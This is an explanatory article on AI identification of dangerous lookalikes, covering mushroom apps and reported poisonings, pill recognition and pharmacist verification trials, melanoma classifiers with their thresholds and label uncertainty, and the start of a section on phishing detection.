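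FungiTastic's second cost task covers species that are missing from the training data. The 2023 photographs include some of these because volunteers keep finding species new to the atlas. The correct answer for them is "unknown", and the task penalizes giving one the name of a known species more heavily than other mistakes. The same formula applies, with a larger W for that mistake.

In their main experiments, Picek and colleagues don't report a score for either cost task, but they measure how well programs separate known from unknown species. The best method used the highest logit and had an AUROC of 83.9%, but a threshold that was right for 95% of one group was right for only 27.7% of the other. Features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, raised the 27.7% to 36.9% but lowered the AUROC to 74.5%. The method that measured the distance to the average of the nearest known species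 had the lowest AUROC with both networks.

The unknown species in this test are ones that people happened to find in Denmark for the first time, rather than deadly lookalikes of common edible species, so even these scores may be too optimistic for the lookalikes, which matter most.

### Has AI caused more poisonings?

Doctors and officials in several countries suspect that people have been poisoned after relying on apps or AI to identify mushrooms. Hodgson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had observed an increase in poisonings after apps identified poisonous species as edible. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, reported in November that French specialists who monitor poisonings had warned of a jump in cases, which they suspect happened because people used AI to identify mushrooms.

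In China, Qianlong's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子* (2026) describes a man in Zhejiang province who picked wild mushrooms and asked an AI tool whether they were poisonous. By this account, the tool told him they were not, so he cooked and ate them and ended up in intensive care with acute kidney failure and muscle breakdown. In the article's own test, several AI tools gave different answers about the same mushroom photograph, but all included a safety warning. It also describes a woman in Hong Kong who found an unfamiliar crab in a cooked seafood dish, learned from an AI tool that it was highly poisonous, and threw the whole dish away.

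Individual cases show that AI can contribute to a poisoning, but a rise in total poisonings doesn't show how often it does. The total also depends on the weather, how many mushrooms grow and how many people pick them. The large swings in Basel-Stadt's yearly inspection numbers suggest how much foraging can vary. Many reported cases don't involve identification at all. The Victorian Poisons Centre took more than 400 calls about mushrooms in 2025, and nearly half were about children under five.

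A better study would compare people who were poisoned with foragers who weren't. Suppose 30% of the patients had used an app. If 30% of other foragers also use one, the figure is no evidence that apps are dangerous. If only 10% do, the patients' odds of having used one were nearly four times as high. Even that difference could partly reflect inexperience, since beginners may be more likely both to use apps and to pick the wrong mushroom, so the study would have to compare people with similar experience.

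Deaths from mushroom poisoning are too rare to show quickly whether identification apps increase them. In *Unreliable AI Tools Generate Mushroom Misinformation*, Claypool cites American records of 133,700 mushroom poisonings over roughly two decades, of which about 700 caused significant harm and 52 were fatal. That is about three deaths a year. If apps raised the number by a fifth, there would be about one extra death every two years, and it would take many years of data to distinguish that increase from chance.

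Health authorities already warn against relying on AI to identify mushrooms. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review of the death cap's main type of poison, reports that the French health agency ANSES advises people not to eat mushrooms that only a smartphone app has identified. In July 2026, Sina's *食品安全丨被AI识图误导，食用有毒菌后进ICU……遇事不决问AI* reported that disease-control authorities in several parts of China had given similar warnings after a number of poisonings. This advice is reasonable even if AI has caused few poisonings so far, because it depends on how often the tools give deadly species an edible name and how little a forager loses by ignoring the tools.

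Authorities differ on what people should do instead. Victoria's Department of Health says no home test separates edible from poisonous mushrooms and tells people to buy their mushrooms from shops. In Germany, where foraging is common, tuenews (2026) directs people who are unsure about their finds to volunteer advisers listed by the German Society for Mycology. An adviser can smell the mushroom, cut it open and, if the forager picked the whole stem, check its base.

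The medical review also warns about using an app to identify a mushroom after eating it. If the app wrongly names a harmless species, the person may put off seeing a doctor, and death cap poisoning already gives no early warning. Victoria's advice is to call the poisons centre immediately after eating a wild mushroom, without waiting for symptoms.

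## Pills

People design tablets, so a tablet, unlike a mushroom, can carry a mark that identifies it. Without that mark, many tablets are nearly impossible to tell apart by eye. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) used 432,734 photographs of filled bottles from an American mail-order pharmacy. About 42% showed white pills and 50% showed round ones. If colour and shape were unrelated, about 21% would show round white pills. At that rate, a catalogue of 5,000 kinds of pill would include about 1,000 that differ only in size and markings.

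The same medicine can also look different depending on who makes it, because each manufacturer of a generic drug makes its own version. A patient who gets the wrong tablets may therefore not suspect an error. According to The Hospitalist, some patients assume that the pharmacist or health plan has switched manufacturers.

### The imprint

Most tablets and capsules sold in the United States must have a printed or pressed code. *Code imprint required*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, says that the code, combined with the pill's size, shape and colour, must identify the active ingredient, the strength and the manufacturer or distributor. For a whole, genuine pill that follows this rule, a clear view of both sides should leave almost no irreducible error.

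An ordinary photograph often doesn't show a pill's imprint code clearly. A code pressed into a white tablet is also white, so the camera records only its faint shadows. Blur or glare can hide these shadows, and handling can wear the code's edges smooth. Splitting a tablet removes part of the code and changes the tablet's shape. Suppose a company stamps "AB 10" on its 10 mg tablet and "AB 40" on its 40 mg tablet, and someone cuts both down the middle. The halves marked "AB" may differ only in size.

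Confusing two strengths of one drug can kill. *Physician and Pharmacist Liability* describes a 67-year-old cancer survivor who took 15 mg of methadone, a strong opioid, twice a day as three 5 mg tablets. A pharmacy technician typed the wrong dose, the pharmacist didn't notice, and she received 10 mg tablets, three of which contain twice her prescribed dose. She was dead four days later, and the pharmacy and pharmacist settled the case for $325,000. *Physician and Pharmacist Liability* attributes the mix-up to the typing error, not to resemblance. A camera that compared the tablets with the typed entry would probably have found a match, so the pharmacy would still have needed to check the original prescription.

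### Naming a loose pill

In 2016, the US National Library of Medicine held a contest in identifying pills from consumer photographs, the kind an ordinary person might take. For each photograph, a program had to rank professional reference images from best match to worst (Yaniv, Faruque and colleagues, 2016, *The national library of medicine pill image recognition challenge*). Entrants could train their programs on 1,000 pills, with 2,000 reference images and 5,000 consumer photographs, and the organisers tested the programs on another 1,000 pills.

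The winning program put the correct image among its top five for 43% of the photographs. The second- and third-place programs did so for 12% and 11%. The official score was mean average precision. A photograph with one correct match scores 1 if that match is ranked first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. The three programs averaged 0.27, 0.09 and 0.08.

In *ePillID Dataset* (2020), Usuyama, Larios Delgado and colleagues built a larger test with 4,902 types of pill. Each type has one reference image of the front and one of the back, but only 960 types have consumer photographs, 3,728 in all. The researchers tested whether their networks could match consumer photographs to reference images for types whose consumer photographs they had left out of the training data.

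An ordinary classifier did poorly with so few examples. Metric learning worked much better. It trains a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures of the same pill and dissimilar lists for pictures of different pills. The training concentrated on hard pairs. To identify a new pill, the program finds the reference images with the most similar lists. The table shows the results for one network, ResNet-152.

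| Training method | Photographs given | Correct pill ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary classification | Front and back | 51.6% |
| Metric learning | Front and back | 91.9% |
| Metric learning | One side | 76.4% |

Showing the classifier both sides of a pill instead of one cut the share of wrong first guesses from about 24% to 8%. An app that receives a photo of only one side should therefore request the other before naming the pill.

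The confidence scores were less reliable than the rankings. When Usuyama and colleagues judged each list of candidates separately, the metric-learning network with both photographs had a mean average precision of 96%. When they pooled the candidates from all the lists and ranked them by confidence, it fell to 79%. A correct match for one pill could have the same score as a wrong match for another, which makes it harder to choose a single threshold for abstaining.

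Some of the remaining errors came from the imprint. All four versions of ResNet-152 that the researchers compared failed on a shiny pill photographed in uneven light and on a pair of pills that looked almost identical except for one character in the imprint. Like the scores from the mushroom app tests, these scores don't separate harmless mistakes from dangerous ones.

*Application of Generative Artificial Intelligence Models for Accurate Prescription Label Identification* describes a 2020 test of a model on blister packs. The model was 96.26% accurate on the backs of the packs, but from the front it confused visually similar drugs such as Ritalin, a stimulant, and atenolol, which slows the heart.

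### Checking a filled bottle

A pharmacy has an easier task than someone with a loose pill, because it knows which medicine should be in the bottle and can photograph every bottle with the same camera and lighting. *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model* reports an average precision of 98.5% across products, so when the model named a product, it was nearly always right. In an earlier simulation, people working without such a model caught 88.2% to 94.2% of wrongly filled prescriptions.

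The model that Lester and colleagues used was 98.46% accurate. An average American community pharmacy filled about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, so at that accuracy the model would misread about 19 bottles a week. Most of these mistakes would be false alarms, in which the model gives a correct pill the wrong name and the pharmacist has to look again. A false-safe error happens only when the bottle contains the wrong pill and the model mistakes it for the prescribed one. That should be rare, but more common than the product of the two error rates, because staff and software may confuse the same lookalikes.

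Lester and colleagues tested whether it helps to show pharmacists the model's uncertainty. Thirty pharmacists each compared 200 photographs of filled bottles with reference images, half of them with AI advice. The model produced 50 predictions for each photograph by randomly switching off parts of its network. Fifteen of the pharmacists saw only whether the pill's features matched, and the other fifteen also saw a chart of the 50 predictions. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was wrong 21% of the time, and 24 of every 100 bottles contained the wrong medicine. The results work out to these numbers of errors per 100 bottles:

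| Help | Wrong medicine accepted | Right medicine rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Advice only | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Advice with uncertainty | 1.2 | 5.7 |

Advice without the chart gave the highest overall accuracy, 94.2% compared with 93.1%, but nearly twice as many patients would have received the wrong medicine. On these figures, showing the uncertainty is worthwhile if accepting a wrong medicine is more than about twice as bad as a needless second check.

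Far fewer bottles contain the wrong medicine in a real pharmacy than in the trial. Suppose 15 in 1,000 do, the advice is always right, and pharmacists respond as they did in the trial. Showing the uncertainty chart would then prevent about 0.6 false-safe errors per 1,000 bottles and cause about 50 extra false alarms. This would be worthwhile only if missing a wrong medicine were at least about 80 times as bad as an unnecessary second check. It surely is for methadone, since the check takes a pharmacist only a moment, but a pharmacy might reasonably show the chart only for dangerous drugs.

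The trial provides little evidence about the most worrying case, in which the model approves the wrong medicine. Pharmacists who saw the model's uncertainty caught 83.3% of these errors, while those who didn't see it caught 76.7%. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the figures represent 25 and 23 errors caught out of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model also never declined to give advice, so the trial didn't test abstention.

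### Newer systems

Recent pill-verification models exceed 98% accuracy, according to *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (September 2026). *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety* (Sai Sachin and Karthikeyan, 2026) reviewed 91 studies and found that few had tested their systems on outside data, on medicines missing from the training set, or in clinics. Accuracy tends to be lower on consumer photographs than on standard reference images.

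Pills in hospital packets can also be hard to identify because they may overlap. *A Forward and Backward Compatible Framework for Few-shot Class-incremental Pill Recognition* (2023) uses 473,148 images of pill packets that staff at seven Chinese hospitals photographed from above and below. A second camera below the packet can capture a code on a pill's underside, but not one that another pill covers.

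Many newer systems combine several kinds of evidence. Some locate the imprint, straighten curved text and read it with character-recognition software. Others use the patient's prescription alongside the picture. The prescription changes the base rates, which helps when someone has emptied a week's medicines onto a table and wants to sort them. In a pharmacy check, it could be harmful because it makes the prescribed drug seem more probable, so the model is more likely to accept a lookalike in its place. It would be safer to identify the pill from the picture alone and then compare the result with the prescription.

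General chat models accept photographs of pills too, but small tests of them can't establish safety. In *Identification of kidney-related medications using AI from self-captured pill images*, Sheikh, Dreesman and colleagues (2024) showed ChatGPT-4 high-quality photographs of 25 medicines. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 25 independent cases would be compatible with an error rate of about 12%. A better test would use pairs of similar-looking dangerous and harmless pills, include photographs with the code hidden, and count how often the model abstains.

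### Removing the resemblance

Manufacturers can change how a tablet or its box looks, which is not possible with a death cap. Hospitals and pharmacies can also arrange their work so that appearance matters less. The World Health Organization's *Medication safety for look-alike, sound-alike medicines* recommends that organisations look for likely mix-ups in advance and build systems that intercept errors before they harm a patient. Its definition of look-alike medicines covers packaging as well as a pill's shape, colour and size.

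Barcodes avoid the problem of appearance almost entirely. A scanner reads a product number from the package and compares it with the prescription, so two white boxes are as easy to distinguish as a white one and a red one. *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Community Pharmacy* (2025), from the US-based Institute for Safe Medication Practices, recommends that pharmacies expand their use of scanning when dispensing medicines and use technology when returning unclaimed medicines to the shelf. If staff put tablets back into the wrong bottle, a later scan would miss the error, because the barcode identifies the bottle and not its contents. Checking a photograph of the tablets could catch it.

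Scanning also fails if people bypass it. ECRI's *Adopt strategies to manage look-alike and/or sound-alike medication name mix-ups* advises staff to have a clear process for barcodes that won't scan, often including an independent check by a second person. It also recommends never relying on colour alone and storing easily confused medicines apart, so that a nurse who reaches for the usual shelf is less likely to find the wrong drug there.

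Colour-coded labels have a mixed record. *Investigation of Redundant Visual Patterns to Improve Usability of Labels* cites a simulated intensive care unit where they helped people identify bags of intravenous fluid, and a 36-month study in an anaesthesiology department where they did not reduce syringe swaps. People who trust the colour may stop reading the label. Hospitals can also buy one of two lookalikes from a different manufacturer, but Ryan, Robertson and Glass (2023), in *Look-alike medications in the perioperative setting*, conclude that researchers still need to test whether such measures prevent harm.

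### Do capital letters help?

Similar names can cause a mix-up before anyone sees a pill. *The problem of look-alike, sound-alike name errors* (2020) gives estimates that confusion between similar names accounts for 6.2% to 14.7% of all medication errors, and notes that similar tablets and packaging add to the risk.

"Tall man" lettering uses capitals to highlight where similar drug names differ. One method starts at the left and capitalises everything after the shared beginning, then returns any shared ending of two or more letters to lower case. Migalastat and miglustat, which treat different inherited diseases, become migALAstat and migLUstat. The US drug regulator, the FDA, began its project on confusing names in 2001 and asks manufacturers to adopt the lettering voluntarily.

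ISMP (2023) cites many studies in which tall man letters, alone or with other changes to the text, helped people perceive names correctly or make fewer errors. Other studies found no benefit. In a 2022 survey of 298 practitioners described in Healthcare Packaging's *ISMP adds mixed case letters to its list drug names*, 94% said their workplace used tall man letters and 95% thought the letters helped reduce selection errors.

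The best evidence against tall man lettering comes from 42 American children's hospitals. Researchers searched pharmacy records from 2004 to 2012, covering more than 1.6 million hospitalisations, for orders that staff had quickly changed from one drug to another with a similar name. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Tall Man Lettering Falls Short as Error Prevention Strategy* reports that these switches occurred in about 0.9 of every 1,000 hospitalisations. The rate did not fall after 2007, when an accreditation body recommended the lettering and many hospitals adopted it. AHRQ PSNet's *Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors* adds that the researchers chose the 12 kinds of error before the analysis, so they couldn't pick pairs to suit their conclusion.

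That result is stronger evidence than the survey, but it doesn't prove that the lettering is useless. The records contain only errors that somebody corrected, so if capitals prevented some errors and also helped staff notice more of the rest, the number of corrections might not change. Some of the switches may also have been deliberate changes of treatment.

ISMP argues that hospitals shouldn't wait for conclusive proof before using such a simple measure, and recommends it as one safeguard among many. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2024) agrees, and gives the example of a doctor choosing from a drop-down list. This position seems reasonable as long as hospitals don't use the lettering in place of scanning. The lettering can't help with the tablets themselves, which rarely have the drug's full name on them.

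### Counterfeit tablets

All of these methods depend on the code on a pill being genuine. Sai Sachin and Karthikeyan warn that recognising a medicine does not confirm that it is genuine. If a counterfeit matches the real tablet's shape, colour and imprint, only chemical testing can show what it contains.

Even if a model reads a tablet's imprint perfectly, its chance of naming the right drug depends on where the tablet came from. If half of the tablets with a certain imprint that people buy from strangers are counterfeit, a model that reports the genuine drug will be wrong about half of them, though it might almost never be wrong about tablets with the same imprint from a licensed pharmacy. An app should therefore say that a pill "matches the appearance of" a medicine, and should not call a tablet of unknown origin safe based on a photograph.

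## Skin lesions

The surface of the skin doesn't reliably show whether a dark spot is a melanoma. An early melanoma can look like a mole, which grows from the same pigment cells, or like a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth that comes from a different kind of skin cell but is often just as dark. A false alarm usually leads to a minor operation, while a missed melanoma has time to thicken, which makes it more likely to spread.

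### What each examination adds

Dermatologists judge a lesion by its asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and change over time. Many use a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that reveals structures below the skin's surface. Even so, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) note in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* that experienced dermatologists rarely detect more than 80% of melanomas. In *Can Dermoscopy Be Used to Predict if a Melanoma Is In Situ*, seven observers tried to separate 110 invasive melanomas from 74 melanomas in situ, which have not grown beyond the skin's outer layer. Individual observers classified 67% to 76% of the lesions correctly, compared with the 60% they would have got right by answering "invasive" every time.

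A second photograph taken a few months later can show whether a lesion has grown. Waiting for it is risky if the lesion is a fast-growing melanoma, but Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) say in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* that most melanomas found by monitoring grow slowly and are not yet invasive.

A patient's history changes the base rate of melanoma. Haggenmüller and colleagues studied 792 lesions that doctors at eight German hospitals suspected of being melanoma. Melanoma made up 6% of the lesions from patients under 35 and 50% of those from patients over 74. Yet Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (*When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, 2026) found that adding age, sex and body site to the outputs of several networks did not meaningfully improve accuracy. The images may already contain some of this information, such as signs of ageing skin.

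In a biopsy, a doctor cuts out all or part of the lesion and a pathologist examines thin slices under a microscope. The slices show individual cells and how deep they have grown. Researchers usually treat the pathologist's diagnosis as the correct answer when they train and test models.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A test's sensitivity is the share of melanomas it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless lesions it clears. A model with 90% sensitivity therefore makes a false-safe error on 10% of melanomas.

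*MDSkin-Net* (2026) describes a model with a sensitivity of 52.1% and a specificity of 94.8% at its default threshold. Melanomas made up 19.5% of the test pictures, far more than a clinic would usually see. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses a collection of 33,126 dermatoscope pictures, 1.8% of which show melanoma. The table applies the model to 10,000 lesions at that lower rate, assuming its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The second row uses a lower threshold, with a specificity calculated from the model's reported results.

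| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Melanomas missed, out of 180 | False alarms | Flagged lesions that are melanoma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 52.1% | 94.8% | 86 | 511 | 16% |
| Lower | 70% | About 86% | 54 | About 1,360 | 8% |

At the default threshold, about 1 in 109 of the lesions that the model labels benign is a melanoma. Without the model, the rate is 1 in 56, so a benign label provides little reassurance. Lowering the threshold catches 32 more melanomas and causes about 850 more false alarms, or roughly 26 for each extra melanoma caught. The lower threshold is worthwhile if missing a melanoma is more than 26 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up.

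The base rate also depends on who has already examined the lesions. About 4% of the biopsied moles and related lesions in one large American health plan were invasive melanomas. In the German hospitals, where doctors suspected melanoma, 34% of the lesions were melanomas, including those in situ. A flagged lesion is therefore much more likely to be a melanoma in a specialist hospital than in a general screening programme, even with the same model and threshold.

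### Is the pathologist right?

*Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) is the largest study of this question. Elmore, its first author, once had a biopsy that received three different readings, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. The study recruited 187 pathologists in ten US states, who each examined 48 of 240 biopsies and made 8,976 diagnoses in total. The researchers sorted the pathologists' many terms into five classes according to the treatment they call for, and compared the resulting diagnoses with the consensus of three experts. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists examined the same slides again without knowing they were the same.

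| Class and example | Matched the experts | Matched another pathologist | Matched their own earlier diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I: common mole | 92% | 71% | 77% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| III: melanoma in situ | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 46% | 63% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 77% | 83% |

The study deliberately included many difficult lesions. Elmore and colleagues estimate that in ordinary practice, where most biopsies show common moles, the experts would confirm 83% of diagnoses, move 8% to a less serious class and 9% to a more serious one. The experts would move 16% of invasive melanoma diagnoses down to class I or II. The pathologists saw only one slide per lesion and could not order special stains or ask a colleague, so diagnoses in practice may be more reliable.

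Experts disagree too. Haggenmüller and colleagues asked eight pathologists, with a median of 34 years' experience, to diagnose the 792 German lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 melanomas in situ. When fewer than five agreed, the most experienced pathologist chose the label. That pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the others and decided the label for 37 of the 199 invasive melanomas, so a model trained on these labels would partly learn one person's threshold for diagnosing invasive melanoma.

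More evidence seems to improve diagnosis. One of the hospitals routinely stains suspicious samples and requires a second pathologist to confirm melanoma. Its diagnoses differed from the panel's for 5.7% of lesions, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the other large centres. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two specialists re-examined 121 lesions and changed five diagnoses from a benign mole to melanoma. All five lesions had looked atypical through a dermatoscope, so a lesion's appearance can still be useful after a biopsy.

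DNA is less decisive for diagnosing skin lesions than for identifying mushroom species. *DNA Methylation Profiling in Melanoma* (2026) tested a classifier that uses chemical marks on a lesion's DNA and found that the classifier was also less accurate for non-invasive melanomas. Researchers still need pathologists' diagnoses to train and check such a test, so uncertainty in those diagnoses affects the test.

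### Scoring a model when experts disagree

Many skin datasets have labels from dermatologists who looked only at photographs. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied one such dataset, which covers 419 conditions and has three ordinary photographs of each case. Several dermatologists ranked the possible diagnoses. The usual method gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place, then treats the condition with the most points as the correct answer.

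In one case, six dermatologists were divided among several diagnoses. Haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, got the most points, although five of the six listed melanoma as a possibility. One model's top three guesses included haemangioma but not melanoma, and another's included both. If haemangioma is the only correct answer, both models are right.

Stutz and colleagues instead draw 1,000 sets of probabilities that fit the dermatologists' rankings. For each set, they check whether the model's guesses include the most probable condition, then average the results. The model that left out melanoma scores 70% or 52%, depending on how the probabilities are drawn, and the other scores 100% or 99%.

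In at least a quarter of cases, the leading diagnosis was substantially uncertain. The usual method typically overstated accuracy, and a model's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points across the 1,000 draws. Accuracy fell much further, and the ranking of the models changed, when a model also had to match the second and third most probable conditions. Sorting the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left many cases unclear. Accuracy on "high-risk cases" therefore depends on how the researchers chose which cases to include.

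Two dermatologists reviewed some of the most disputed cases and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive pictures, rather than to mistakes. This suggests that much of the error cannot be reduced using those photographs alone. The adjusted scores depend on how much the researchers trust the dermatologists, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of trust levels. Adjusting the scores this way cannot reveal a melanoma that every dermatologist mistook for a mole.

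*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. Developers could report accuracy separately for cases with high and low agreement, so readers can see how much of a low score comes from disputed labels.

### Pictures that defeat both networks and dermatologists

Cino and colleagues looked for pictures that both neural networks and dermatologists find hard to classify. They trained five kinds of network on ISIC 2019, a public collection of dermatoscope pictures, and found 823 pictures that all five got wrong. If the networks' errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been about three at most. Training on the same pictures can lead networks to make the same mistakes, so the researchers also tested six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years'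 experience.

The dermatologists examined 190 of the hard pictures and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their majority diagnosis detected 90% of melanomas in the easy group but only 53% in the hard one, and specificity fell from 88% to 65%. The 90% is imprecise because the easy group contained only 10 melanomas. In the hard group, they mistook 18 of 58 melanomas for moles, 13 of 26 moles for melanomas, and 10 of 22 benign keratoses for melanomas. The dermatologists had not learned from the networks' training pictures, so shared blind spots are unlikely to explain all the errors.

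Some of the pictures were blurred. Cino and colleagues tested an automatic blur filter, and one setting rejected 83% of the blurred pictures but also 37% of the good ones. An app could ask for a new photograph whenever the filter rejects one, but many of these requests would be unnecessary.

Wrong labels could explain other errors. If a pathologist had mistaken a mole for a melanoma, the networks and the dermatologists would appear wrong when they called it a mole. Cino and colleagues think this is unlikely because biopsies had confirmed most of the labels they could trace, but Elmore and colleagues' results show that a biopsy doesn't rule out a wrong label.

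### Missing fewer melanomas

Barata and colleagues trained a network on 10,015 pictures to recognise seven conditions, then tested it on 1,511 others. With ordinary training, it detected 61.4% of the 171 melanomas. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, using a table of rewards and penalties written by dermatologists that treated some mistakes as worse than others. The network then detected 79.5% of the melanomas, missing 35 instead of 66. Errors on all other lesions rose by 66, about two for each additional melanoma detected. Some of these errors probably confused one harmless condition with another and wouldn't lead to an operation.

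The reward-trained model also helped dermatologists more than the original model did. In a test with 89 dermatologists, their sensitivity for melanoma was 62.4% without help, 69.4% with the original model and 83.9% with the reward-trained model.

When the only choice was whether to remove a lesion, a simpler method worked about as well as training with the experts' rewards. Ten experts each chose the probability of cancer at which they would operate. Applying their thresholds to the original model led to the removal of 85.4% of melanomas on average, compared with 82.5% for the reward-trained model, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits Elkan's advice to leave training unchanged and account for the harm of each kind of error afterwards.

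Reward training did better when the model could also recommend monitoring. Barata and colleagues simulated the care of 524 high-risk patients with 7,375 lesions, including 55 very early melanomas.

| Method | Melanomas removed, out of 55 | Patients losing more than three harmless lesions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act on the most probable diagnosis | 5 | 2 |
| Experts' median threshold | 14 | 13 |
| Lowest threshold chosen by an expert | 27 | 98 |
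| Reward training | 34 | 23 |

The reward-trained model would also monitor 11 of the remaining melanomas and dismiss 10, but it would monitor 3,045 (42%) of the harmless lesions. The comparison may favour this model, because it considered how each lesion differed from the patient's other lesions.

Other researchers have tested abstention by referring the cases with the most uncertain predictions. The model in *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* was 89.7% accurate on all cases and 95.1% accurate after referring 20% of them. For the model in *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, accuracy rose from 92.4% to 98.2% at the same referral rate. That means that per 1,000 lesions, errors fell from 103 to 39 for the first model and from 76 to 14 for the second. Each model had correctly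 classified more than two-thirds of the 200 lesions it referred.

Those totals count a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm. In the ensemble study, the model also missed a smaller share of melanomas among the lesions it still answered after referral, but some confident errors remained.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) tested it on HAM10000, a public collection in which moles are by far the largest class. The sets met their overall guarantee, but they contained the true label more often than promised for moles and less often than promised for melanoma. The method has the same weakness with deadly mushrooms, and the remedy in both cases is a separate threshold for the dangerous class.

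### Conditions missing from the training data

Hundreds of skin conditions are too rare for a model to learn individually. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used cases of 26 common conditions and 199 rare ones from clinics in California and Hawaii. They trained a model on all the common conditions and 68 of the rare ones, and kept 65 other rare conditions for the test.

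An earlier method put all the rare training conditions into a single "don't know" class. Roy and colleagues gave each its own class and added up their probabilities to decide when to abstain. They also trained the network to separate rare conditions from common ones. A group of networks trained this way detected unseen conditions with an AUROC of 83.0%, compared with 76.4% for a group that used the earlier method. For unseen conditions that could kill or permanently disable, the AUROC rose from 81.6% to 89.2%, though the test had only 64 such cases.

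The method still requires many referrals. A threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group misclassified 61% of the other, down from 75%. Melanoma is one of the common conditions, so the test doesn't measure whether the method prevents missed melanomas.

Roy and colleagues also scored the models with penalties of 1 for any wrong diagnosis and 0.5 for abstaining on a common condition. They lowered the total penalty, but they penalized mistaking a melanoma for a mole no more than confusing two rashes. A developer who used these penalties to set a threshold would refer too few possible melanomas.

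### Does abstention work equally well on dark skin?

These studies include too few cases from patients with dark skin to show whether the methods work equally well across skin types. Roy and colleagues' best method had an AUROC of 94.3% for patients with the two darkest of six skin types and 82.9% for those with the two lightest, but the figure for dark skin comes from only 46 cases. Of the 792 German lesions, 16 came from patients known to have one of the three darkest skin types.

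*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025) compared ISIC pictures with the ASAN collection, from a hospital in Seoul. Each case got a set of possible labels, and the target was for 80% of the sets to include the true diagnosis. Most ISIC cases had one or two labels, while most ASAN cases had several. A rule that refers any case with several labels would therefore refer a larger share of the Korean patients. Skin tone may not be the cause, because the collections also differ in the kinds of pictures and conditions they contain. An 80% target would be too low for melanoma, since up to a fifth of the sets could leave out the true diagnosis.

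If a model often abstains on images of dark skin because its confidence is low, patients with dark skin will face more delays and biopsies. If it makes errors with high confidence instead, they will get fewer referrals and more missed cancers. Equal AUROCs across skin types wouldn't rule out either problem, because the same threshold can produce different referral rates in groups whose scores differ. Developers should report both the referral rate and the share of missed melanomas for each skin type.

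### Could finding more melanomas do harm?

More sensitive tools can lead to more biopsies, and pathologists will then misdiagnose some harmless lesions as melanoma. In the example with 10,000 lesions, lowering the threshold added about 850 false alarms. If doctors biopsied all of them and every one was a common mole, pathologists with the error rates in Elmore and colleagues' study would diagnose about 4 as invasive melanoma and another 17 as severely abnormal moles or melanoma in situ. The lower threshold would also find 32 real melanomas. A dermatologist who examined the flagged lesions first would probably avoid many of these biopsies.

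Overdiagnosis, a different problem, means correctly diagnosing a cancer that would never have caused harm. Doctors can't identify it in an individual patient, because they remove the melanoma and never learn what it would have done. It is a particular concern with screening, since most melanomas that screening finds are thin.

The argument for finding thin melanomas is that they are much easier to cure. Haggenmüller and colleagues attribute the worldwide rise in melanoma largely to ultraviolet exposure, which would mean that many of the additional cancers are dangerous. Elmore and colleagues see potential for both overdiagnosis and underdiagnosis. Ultraviolet exposure and overdiagnosis may each explain part of the rise, and a tool's higher sensitivity doesn't show how many lives it would save.

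The threshold should reflect this uncertainty. Missing a thick melanoma may kill the patient, while removing a slow-growing melanoma in situ three months late may do little harm. A model that penalizes both errors equally will recommend too many operations for slow-growing melanomas. The experts in Barata and colleagues' study allowed for this by setting only a moderate penalty for monitoring an early melanoma.

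In January 2024, the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that measures how light scatters in a lesion, to help primary care doctors decide which patients to refer to a skin specialist. Cancer is usually rarer among the lesions these doctors see than among those specialists see, so a larger share of its alarms will be false. A trial could randomly assign clinics to use such a device or not, then count biopsies, thick melanomas and deaths over several years. If the clinics with the device found many more thin melanomas but had just as many thick ones later, much of the extra detection would probably be overdiagnosis.

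## Phishing and mimicry, where the resemblance is produced on purpose or by selection

A phishing attacker usually copies a brand's login page to fool a person, not to evade a detector. The copy looks like the genuine page but belongs to a different class because it sends the password to a thief. To evade a detector, an attacker alters a page that is already phishing so that the detector stops flagging it. If the altered page still works as phishing, it is a true adversarial example. Hiding a page from a scanner also attacks the detection system, but it produces no adversarial example because the classifier never receives the page.

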